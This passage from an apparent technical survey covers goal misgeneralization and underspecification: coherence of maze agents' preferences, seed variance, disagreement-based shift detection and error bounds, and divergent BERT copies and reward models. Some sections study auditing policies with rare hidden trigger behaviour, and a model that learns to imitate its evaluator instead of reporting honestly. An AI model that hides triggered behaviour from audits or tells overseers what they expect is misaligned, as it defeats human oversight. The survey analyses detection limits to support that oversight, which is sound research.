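Weaker oddities are less convincing evidence of a different goal. Agent 6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, which no consistent ranking allows. But all three preferences were close to an even split, and the paper calls the cycle almost certainly a statistical artefact. The experiment produced 5,632 preference figures, so about 15 should be more than three standard errors off by chance. The obvious remedy is to retest any suspected outlier on new levels.

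Other outliers show why both measures are necessary. Agents 2505 and 9986 both had no colour preference, but agent 2505 was skilled in every test, while agent 9986 was much less capable when the lines were bright in only one channel. Agent 2875 did worse than random when both lines were of that kind, so its choices there are not evidence of a goal.

### When choices add up to a goal

An agent's strong preference in one test may not carry over to the next. Describing an agent as having a goal is more useful if its choices in some situations predict its choices in others. Brown and Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 maze agents. Twelve had learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross. The other 96 were copies of those twelve, trained a second time with a goal chosen from eight objects.

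Their test, which uses the preference scores described earlier for 24 objects, is quite demanding. If an agent chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at odds of 2 to 1, the scores imply that it should choose A over C at odds of 6 to 1. Nothing in the basic training requires this, because each training maze contained only one object.

The agents largely passed this test. Scores fitted to three quarters of the 276 pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 points. It also comes from a larger set of 297 agents, many of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The reported standard error of 0.18 points implies that individual agents' accuracies had a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so the high average doesn't hide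 a large group of incoherent agents.

The agents' choices also reflected their training history. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two training goals shared a feature, the first could prevent the agent from learning part of the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

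Brown and Young's method for predicting choices from training history, fitted to all the agents, correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3%. Two agents with the same final training can therefore have different goals left over from earlier stages.

The study does not show how much goals vary between identical training runs, because each training sequence was run with only one seed. Some of the difference between any two of these agents may be due to the random seed.

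### What coherent choices leave open

Coherence is good evidence against erratic behaviour. If an agent's choices followed no pattern across pairs, scores fitted to some of them would not help predict the rest. Coherence is weaker evidence about what the scores measure. An agent that always heads for whichever object is brighter in the green channel would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, but the ranking would reflect how visible the objects are.

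The score for reaching neither object has the same ambiguity. Brown and Young set it to zero, so a negative score means the agent usually leaves an object alone. Most objects had negative scores on average across their agents. This could mean the agents' goals did not include reaching those objects, or the agents did not recognize them as things to reach.

*Goal misgeneralization* as defined earlier requires only behaviour consistent with a goal. Coherent choices can establish this, but not that the agent represents the goal internally or would overcome new obstacles to reach it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a good score shows only that a formal model fits the system. That seems right, but a model that fits much better than its rivals is still useful for prediction.

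Langosco and colleagues make the comparison with a rival model explicit. They compare how probable an agent's path $\tau$ is under two hypotheses:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first averages over rewards $R$ that an agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over devices, which are fixed rules $d$ that have no goal. The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each reward or rule.

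One test used a small grid in which every accessible square was a possible goal. One policy kept going to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. Its path was about eight million times more probable under the hypothesis that it was an agent than under the alternative, which correctly identifies it as a skilled agent with the wrong goal. Another policy had memorized a route and behaved randomly when it started somewhere else. The calculation gave it only a 7% chance of being an agent. So the method can distinguish a different goal from lost skill in a case where the answer is known. But it needs a list of possible goals with sensible weights, and the computation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

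### Chance within a single model

Language models, like agents, can behave differently when they repeat the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by running one fixed model on the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split its error into a consistent part and a variable part,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

and report variance as a share of the total. The share is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent direction. It rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

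Bias, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, can also come from a lack of skill. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has most likely got the chemistry wrong. Hägele and colleagues also never retrain the model, so their method can't show whether another training run would have produced a different bias. An undetermined goal should appear as low variance within each model but different behaviour across models.

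### Chance in the choice of test inputs

The remaining source of noise is the finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) asks whether networks that differ only in their seed differ in quality or only do better by chance on particular test items. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10. Their average test accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart.

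A simple way to check for luck is to divide the test set in two. Jordan ranked the networks by their accuracy on one half of the test pictures, then measured their accuracy on the other. The top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so almost all of their advantage was luck.

Errors on different pictures were also close to independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one picture right and 60.7% got another right. If these events were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% actually did.

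This leads to a way of estimating the real variation. Let $\mathrm{err}_S$ be a network's error rate on a test set of $n$ items and $\mathrm{err}_i$ its error on item $i$, which is 0 or 1. All variances are over training runs. The estimate of the real variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right).$$

The sum gives the variance that independent errors would produce. The remaining variance comes from errors that tend to occur together. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors would have produced 0.145. The real standard deviation was therefore only about 0.033 points.

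Some training procedures produce real differences in accuracy between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points, but only 0.21 when counting just the real differences. For the larger model, it was 2.24 points, and still 2.08 when counting just the real differences.

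Jordan's proof does not depend on what the 0 or 1 stands for, so the same formula works when it records an agent's choice. This is useful because agents with different goals can have the same error rate. Suppose half of 100 maze agents reach the gem first on 80% of levels and the other half on 20%. On any given level, about half of the agents choose the gem. If the choices were independent from level to level, the share of 1,000 levels on which an agent chose the gem would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points across agents. It would actually be 30 points, because an agent that chooses the gem on one level is more likely to choose it on the others.

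A difference this large would be obvious with ten agents, but telling 0.149 from 0.145 takes thousands of training runs. For designers with only a few runs, Jordan gives a formula that applies to problems with two classes. If the real variation is negligible, the standard deviation of test error between runs is about $\sqrt{e/2n}$, where $e$ is the average error rate and $n$ is the number of test items. With 5% error and 1,000 test items, that is 0.5 points. The formula assumes that the runs are well calibrated as a group. For example, if 30% of the networks call each picture in a set a cat, about 30% of those pictures should be cats. This assumption may fail on unfamiliar data.

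Real differences also become larger on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The estimated real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Networks that did well on the sketches also tended to do better on another unfamiliar set that included many sketch-like images (a weak relationship, $R^2 = 0.14$), but they did no better on a third set of other unfamiliar pictures. This pattern rules out chance, but it can't show whether the networks learned different rules or some are just better at recognizing sketches.

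## Tests and guarantees based on disagreement

Under the strong assumption that the intended rule belongs to a known class of rules, agreement among models can prove that their answer is correct. The models must include every rule in that class that fits the training data perfectly. The intended rule fits the data, so it is one of these models. If they all give the same answer to an input, that is the intended rule's answer.

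El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, turn this argument into a classifier that can decline to answer. It answers only where all the models in the set agree, so it never makes a mistake. They also prove that no other classifier with this guarantee can answer more often.

With a class containing only the rules "get the coin" and "go right", such an agent would play ordinary CoinRun levels and stop as soon as the two rules required different moves. The proof doesn't depend on the input distribution, so it also holds out of distribution. The distribution affects only how often the classifier abstains.

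For a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ and $m$ training examples, the share of familiar inputs that the classifier answers is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\,O\!\left(|\mathcal{F}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of rules, which makes the formula useless for neural networks. For infinite classes there is no general guarantee. Even with linear classifiers, some distributions force the classifier to abstain on everything, although it does much better when the data form a few bell-shaped clusters.

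For linear classifiers, disagreement can be tested without listing every rule that fits the data. The test adds a new input to the training data with the label 1 and checks whether a line can still separate the classes, then does the same with the label 0. If both attempts succeed, two rules that fit the data disagree about this input, and the classifier abstains. This is an exact version of training a second model to disagree with the first.

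### What the proof needs

Neither of the proof's conditions is safe to assume for neural networks. Designers have only a sample of the equally accurate models, so fifty networks may agree on an input when a fifty-first, had it been trained, would have disagreed. The intended rule is often missing from that sample, and it may also be missing from the full set.

When labels are noisy, the intended rule makes mistakes on the training data, so requiring a perfect fit excludes it. Allowing some training errors can bring it back, but the models in the resulting larger set agree less often. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the noise-free assumption and show that a classifier that may abstain can match the best rule in the class. This guarantee is much weaker, since the best rule in the class may be a shortcut.

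Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, keep the assumption that the true rule is in the class but allow any test inputs at all, even ones that an adversary has chosen. Their learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to answer. The class must have a bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner then satisfies

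$$\text{share of familiar inputs rejected} + \text{share of test inputs answered wrongly} \le \varepsilon.$$

The guarantee does not specify how many unfamiliar inputs the learner will answer. If every test level has a displaced coin, the learner can satisfy the condition by rejecting all of them.

The algorithm repeatedly looks for models that fit the training data but differ from a base model on the test inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they differ. As *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* points out, the algorithm assumes noise-free labels, two classes and a perfect training procedure. The number of examples needed at each step also grows with the square of the training set's size, so a training set of 10,000 examples would require roughly 100 million.

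### Estimating error from two runs

A method that needs far fewer resources uses disagreement to estimate how often a model is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, train the same network twice, run both copies on unlabelled inputs, and use the share of inputs on which their answers differ as the estimate of the error rate.

There is no obvious reason for this to work, since two models with error $e$ can disagree at a rate of up to $2e$. Yet on several standard image datasets, the disagreement was close to $e$. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

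| What differed between the runs | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training pictures | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training pictures and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Imagine training the network very many times. The runs are calibrated as a group if, among the inputs that a share $q$ of runs assign to some class, a share $q$ really belong to it. With two classes, consider the inputs that a share $q$ of runs call a cat. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability

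$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

By calibration, a share $q$ of these inputs are cats, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ are not cats, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability $q$. The expected error is therefore also $2q(1-q)$, so a random run disagrees with the true label as often as it disagrees with another run. If 80% of the runs say "cat", both rates are 32%.

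This condition assumes that the runs share no shortcuts. At $q = 1$, it requires the answer to be right whenever every run agrees on it. If every CoinRun agent runs past the displaced coin, the estimated error is zero but the actual error is large.

The estimate also became unreliable in some of the paper's own tests. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of a dataset's four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement was close to error for most combinations, but not when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

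Designers also can't find out in advance whether the estimate will hold. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, even on ordinary test pictures. Calibration was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds pictures from another source, so good calibration on familiar data doesn't carry over to unfamiliar data.

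Even so, error rose almost linearly with disagreement in the experiment, and calibration does not explain why. Disagreement between two runs may therefore be useful for deciding which new inputs to examine first, but agreement does not guarantee that the models are right.

### Detectron: testing how easily models can disagree

Detectron, the method in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, asks whether the training data constrain the answers on new inputs less than on familiar ones. It starts from a deployed classifier and a small set of $N$ unlabelled new inputs, and then does the following:

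1. It trains another model of the same type to fit the original training data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new inputs. Each disagreement has a weight of $1/(N+1)$, so all of them together count for less than one training example.
2. It sets aside the inputs on which the new model managed to disagree and trains another model to disagree on the rest. It repeats this until there are up to five models, then records the share of the $N$ inputs on which at least one of them disagreed.
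3. It does the same with $N$ familiar inputs that were not in the training data, 100 times with different samples and seeds. This gives the range of disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.
4. It raises an alarm if the share for the new inputs is higher than in 95% of the familiar rounds.

Disagreement on new inputs needs to be compared with disagreement on familiar ones because, with enough training, the models can disagree about almost anything. In one experiment, the gap between the two was largest after about 50 batches of training and later shrank as disagreement approached 100% on both.

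The paper tested Detectron on three shifts that substantially reduced accuracy: a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, and heart disease records from different health systems. The table shows how often each method detected the shift at a 5% false alarm rate. The "retrained" columns use disagreement among ordinary networks trained with different seeds.

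| Shift | Retrained, 10 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Retrained, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | 23% | 37% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 10% | 97% | 13% | 96% |
| Heart disease | 2% | 24% | 32% | 82% |

Retrained networks performed noticeably worse on the tissue slides from the new hospital, but their disagreement was barely distinguishable from a false alarm. Anyone relying on retraining alone would probably have missed the problem. Models trained to disagree detected the shift from only ten slides.

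An alarm is weaker evidence about goals because, as with any forced disagreement, the models may differ over something irrelevant, such as how the slides were stained. But there is some evidence that the disagreements are not arbitrary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, as Detectron set aside the pictures its models disagreed about, the deployed classifier's accuracy on the rest rose, so the pictures set aside must have included many of the classifier's mistakes.

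The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret, because the new models are of the same type as the deployed one and get the same kind of training. If that training rarely finds the intended rule, the new models may fail to disagree with the deployed model even where it is wrong.

### Bounding the error with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar adversary to calculate an upper limit on a model's error. The disagreement discrepancy between two models is how much more they disagree on new data than on familiar data:

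$$\Delta(h, h') = P_{\text{new}}(h \neq h') - P_{\text{familiar}}(h \neq h').$$

Let $y^*$ be the true labelling rule. A model's error is its disagreement with $y^*$, so

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(h) = \mathrm{err}_{\text{familiar}}(h) + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

Nobody can calculate the last term without labels for the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg replace $y^*$ with a critic $h'$, a second model trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

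$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \le \mathrm{err}_{\text{familiar}}(h) + \Delta(h, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_F + 4n_N)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_F\,n_N}},$$

where $n_F$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of familiar and new inputs, and the first two terms on the right are the measured values.

Suppose a model gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong, and its critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar inputs and 28% of new ones. The discrepancy is 25 points. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta = 1\%$, the last term adds about 3.4 points, so the error on new inputs is at most about 33%.

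The key assumption is that the true rule contradicts the model no more than the critic does. This is weaker than the assumption in the unanimity proof, which requires the true rule to be among the candidates. It is often plausible because the critic, unlike the true rule, was trained to contradict the model. In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on many image datasets, the bound held almost every time.

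This method can still fail in the case that matters most for shared shortcuts, when the network's features capture only the shortcut. The critics are linear classifiers on the network's own features. Suppose a bird classifier has learned features that describe only the background, and the new pictures all have mismatched backgrounds. The critic then can't distinguish a waterbird on land from a land bird on land. It can't disagree with the network on the new pictures without also disagreeing on the familiar ones, so the discrepancy is about zero even though the true error has risen to nearly 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that a network's features are usually richer than this.

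### The 2025 correction

These methods minimize a substitute for the count of disagreements, because training needs a smooth loss and the count isn't smooth. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the substitutes used by Detectron and by Rosenfeld and Garg can reach their minimum without maximizing the discrepancy.

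Detectron's loss illustrates the problem. If the deployed model answers $y$ and there are $K$ classes, the loss is the average of $-\log p_c$ over the $K-1$ other classes, where $p_c$ is the new model's probability for class $c$. This rewards spreading probability evenly over the other classes, for example over B and C when the answer to avoid is A.

| Probabilities for A, B, C | Answer | Detectron's loss | Corrected loss |
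|---|:---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | A | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | B | 2.31 | 0.01 |

Detectron's loss is lower for the first model, which still answers A, than for the second, which clearly disagrees. The corrected loss, $-\log(1 - p_y)$, depends only on the probability of the answer to avoid.

The flaw matters for inputs that occur in both the familiar and the new data, because the critic has to balance agreeing on one against disagreeing on the other. If both datasets have equal weight, the critic should disagree on any input that is more common in the new data. With ten classes, the critic that minimizes Detectron's loss still agrees on inputs up to nine times as common there, and the one that minimizes Rosenfeld and Garg's loss agrees on inputs up to 1.8 times as common. A critic that disagrees too little makes the error bound look tighter than it should be.

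Marchant and colleagues also present a proof that their loss maximizes the discrepancy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough critic. The claim seems slightly too strong if the critic answers with its most probable class. If 45% of an input's total weight comes from the familiar data and 55% from the new data, the loss is lowest at $p_y = 0.45$. A critic that splits the remaining 0.55 evenly between two other classes still answers $y$, although it should disagree.

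The correction helps in practice. The corrected loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. It also improved Detectron on heart disease records with five levels of severity. With ten new patients, Detectron's score for telling shifted samples from ordinary ones rose from 0.82 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Marchant and colleagues set a very low allowed failure rate for the bounds, the bounds exceeded it with either loss. The bounds still depend on an assumption about the critic that may not hold.

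### Proving that policies behave identically

In a small enough environment, software can check every state a policy can reach rather than a sample of them. Gross and colleagues used their version of this check on a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They calculated an optimal policy and trained 100 networks to imitate it, changing only the seed. The check sorted the networks into ten groups, and networks in the same group behaved identically. The 82 networks in the largest group were certain to complete all five jobs. The networks in the other groups sometimes or always failed.

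For each of the 82 networks, Gross and colleagues ranked the ten input features by how strongly a small change in each would affect the network's output. The rankings differed between networks. Some, for example, depended more on the fuel level than on the taxi's horizontal position, while others did the opposite. Most of the published differences are small swaps of this kind, so the rankings alone don't show that the networks follow different rules.

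The networks differed more clearly on a harder task. The table shows each of five behaviourally identical networks' probability of completing all its jobs as the number of jobs increases.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
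| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

So even networks proven to agree in one environment may disagree in a slightly different one. In this case the networks probably lost skill, since nothing suggests that any of them was competently pursuing a different goal.

Gross and colleagues distinguish policies that behave identically but have different internals from the more familiar case of policies that earn the same return by behaving differently, such as by taking two equally short routes. This matters for detecting undetermined goals because even an exhaustive check of ordinary CoinRun levels can't separate goals that produce the same behaviour there. Designers have to change the environment or look inside the agents. But an exhaustive check will find cases where an agent earns full reward while doing something odd in a rare situation that already occurs in the environment.

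### How many questions an audit needs

When the environment is too large for an exhaustive check, an auditor has to choose which states to examine. The limit that Shihab and colleagues found for their hidden-branch environment, where each of $M$ equally good policies acts unusually on one branch of its own, has a short proof. Suppose all $M$ policies are equally likely and the auditor looks up the action on $n$ different branches. With probability $n/M$, one of these is the policy's own branch, and the auditor has identified it. Otherwise, $M-n$ policies remain and nothing distinguishes them, so a guess is right with probability $1/(M-n)$. The total chance of success is

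$$\frac{n}{M} + \frac{M-n}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{M-n} = \frac{n+1}{M}.$$

With 1,000 policies, 100 queries have only a 10.1% chance of identifying the right one. Comparing two of these policies directly wouldn't help much either, because they differ on just two of the 1,000 branches.

The result depends on a sparsity condition, which requires that in every state all but at most $b$ of the $M$ policies give the same response. The chance of success after $n$ queries is then at most $(nb+1)/M$. In the hidden-branch environment, $b = 1$. If $b$ were 5, the limit for 100 queries among 1,000 policies would rise to 50.1%.

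Without sparsity, even a large set of policies can be easy to audit. An 8 × 8 grid has 3,432 shortest paths between opposite corners, but at the starting square half of them go right and half go down. An auditor can identify the whole path with 14 queries by looking up the action at each square and following it to the next.

Audits require much more data when the auditor sees only sampled actions instead of exact probabilities. Suppose there are 64 situations that might trigger unusual behaviour, and a trigger raises the probability of one action from 50% to 54%. Detecting whether any of the 64 is a trigger then takes on the order of 40,000 samples.

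A trusted reference policy can remove the difficulty. Shihab and colleagues penalize each policy's score by $\lambda$ times its distance from the reference, measured by the states it visits and the actions it takes there. Any policy within $\alpha$ of the best possible penalized score must be within $\alpha/\lambda$ of the reference. On a 6 × 6 grid with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this cuts the 252 shortest paths to one. But the reference must already behave as intended, including in the rare situations that worry the designers.

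### Correct feedback can leave honesty undetermined

Some goals remain undetermined even if every training label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals ("goal-environment ambiguity") if, on every training distribution, the same policies are optimal for both. The paper applies this definition to training a system to report honestly what it believes, even about things its developers can't check.

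Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and a system trains on the labels. The engineer makes no mistakes in the training data but would overlook some subtle bugs elsewhere. The system can learn either to report whether it thinks the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code with bugs the engineer would overlook.

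The paper proves that training may produce the system that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong on some other distribution, and if the training method does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. Such a method therefore cannot guarantee honesty if it uses only the system's behaviour. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, the result is worse, because every system that performs optimally then imitates the evaluator.

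The theorem depends mainly on the indifference assumption. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem does not show how often they would produce an honest system. Methods that inspect a system's internals could also favour honesty. The proof also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Dropping these last two assumptions would probably make honesty harder to achieve, since a question might not correspond to anything in the system's model of the world.

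The unanimity rule would handle the code example safely if someone had the complete set of optimal systems. Honest systems and imitators would disagree about code with subtle bugs, so the combined classifier would abstain. If someone had only a sample, and it contained only imitators, the classifier would approve the code.

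## What the spread looks like in language and reward models

One of the clearest early samples of equally accurate language models consists of 100 copies of BERT, a tiny model by current standards. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the copies to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

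On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the subject and object change places and the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

The weak copies relied on word overlap. If all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first, the copies predicted that the first implied the second. This works well enough on ordinary examples, but a copy that follows the rule strictly gets every swapped pair wrong.

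Disagreement differed just as much between the standard test and the swapped pairs. On the standard test, two copies gave different labels to 6.9% of the examples on average, although at their accuracy they could have disagreed on up to about 32%. On the swapped pairs, the best and worst copies disagreed 66.2% of the time.

Still, the copies don't divide neatly into some that learned grammar and some that didn't. Even the best copy did only modestly better on the swapped pairs than the 50% expected from guessing, and the average was 19%. On passive sentences, nearly all the copies made the same mistake, judging that "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor", and no copy scored above 4% on such pairs. Disagreement among the 100 models therefore shows that training left one rule undetermined, but it doesn't expose the shortcut they share.

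### Separate regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked what lies between two of these copies. They mixed the weights of copies $A$ and $B$ in varying proportions,

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,$$

and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary test examples. If the loss rises well above that of both copies somewhere along the way, a barrier separates them.

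Barriers were low among copies that did well on the word-overlap tests and among copies that did badly, but high between the two kinds. When Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by these barriers alone, they found a larger group that was sensitive to sentence structure and a smaller one that treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

The copies in the larger group tended to label a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it. For example, they would wrongly label "If the artist slept, the actor ran" as implying "The artist slept". The bag-of-words copies tended to do better on such pairs. Someone who picked the copy with the best score on swapped sentences could therefore end up with one that uses a different shortcut.

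In a similar experiment on recognizing duplicate questions, longer training sometimes moved weak copies near the boundary between the groups into the better group, but it moved those near the centre of the weak group further into it. Slightly perturbing a copy from one group would probably never produce a copy from the other.

The two kinds of copy also differ internally. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. When both copies were of the same kind, accuracy barely fell, wherever the switch came. When they were of different kinds, accuracy barely fell if the switch came early, but it fell a lot once more than about 75% of the layers came from the first copy. So the two kinds seem to share most of their processing and diverge near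 the end.

Both comparisons used only ordinary examples, which makes them attractive when nobody knows what kind of situation would distinguish the models. But Brown and colleagues had already sorted the copies by their scores on the special sentences. A barrier can show that two models differ, but finding out how they differ takes further work.

### Reward models under optimization

A reward model scores the answers of a language model during training. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model's probability that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$ is

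$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt changes no preference. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) removed this harmless ambiguity by adding a penalty that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

The researchers pretrained five language models with different seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, with nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% for judging summaries and 69.2% for judging helpfulness, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

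The first test was best-of-$n$ selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. The other reward models rated the selected answer lower than the selecting model did. That alone proves little, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours answers that the selecting model happened to overrate. But reward models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model rated the answer higher than those from other runs did, so they must have shared some of its errors. Varying only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have understated the disagreement.

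When choosing the best of 16 summaries or helpful answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Independent random choices would differ 94% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be between answers of nearly equal quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a language model that writes summaries (the policy) to earn high scores from one reward model. As training went on, the reward models agreed less on how to rank the policy's summaries. Agreement fell most when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds. The decline in agreement is better evidence than the disagreement at any one moment, because two models with 70% accuracy could already disagree on up to 60% of ordinary pairs.

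Combining five reward models helped, especially when their pretraining seeds differed. In one comparison, the selected summary beat the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from separate runs. But all the reward models shared some errors. Policies trained for better summaries wrote much longer ones whichever reward model they used, and the length doubled with the combined score.

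Changing the base model instead of the seed can produce even more lasting differences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models, using the same preference data and settings. They then used the reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships relatively higher.

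With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it, and even then a similar gap remained between Qwen, a third model family, and the other two. The preference data evidently did not determine these rankings. But the base models differ in much more than their random seed, so the result doesn't show how much two runs of one developer's procedure would vary.

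### Equal accuracy, different teaching

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly, while a much less accurate one improves it faster. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of learning also depends on how far apart they are.

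Suppose a policy writes answers A and B about equally often and almost never writes C.

| Answer | True reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, while model 2 gets only one pair right because it puts the worst answer, C, first. But model 1 gives nearly the same score to A and B, the two answers the policy writes. The variance of its scores over the policy's answers is about 0.000025, compared with 0.25 for model 2. Model 2 therefore pushes the policy from B towards A 100 times as hard at the start of training. If training goes on long enough for the policy to discover C, model 2 will do harm because it scores C highest.

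In general, Razin and colleagues show that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the scores under the initial policy. Their comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the same conclusion.

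This complicates any comparison of policies trained with different reward models. If one policy behaves worse, its reward model may have ranked answers by something else, or it may have ranked them correctly but trained the policy too slowly. Best-of-$n$ selection avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. The different winners that Eisenstein and colleagues found must therefore come from differences in how the reward models rank answers.

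### Seeds in pretraining

Direct evidence about pretraining seeds comes mostly from small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was generally similar across seeds, but a few runs were outliers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the seeds at each size to measure how much the models' predictions for the next word differed. They used KL divergence and found four phases:

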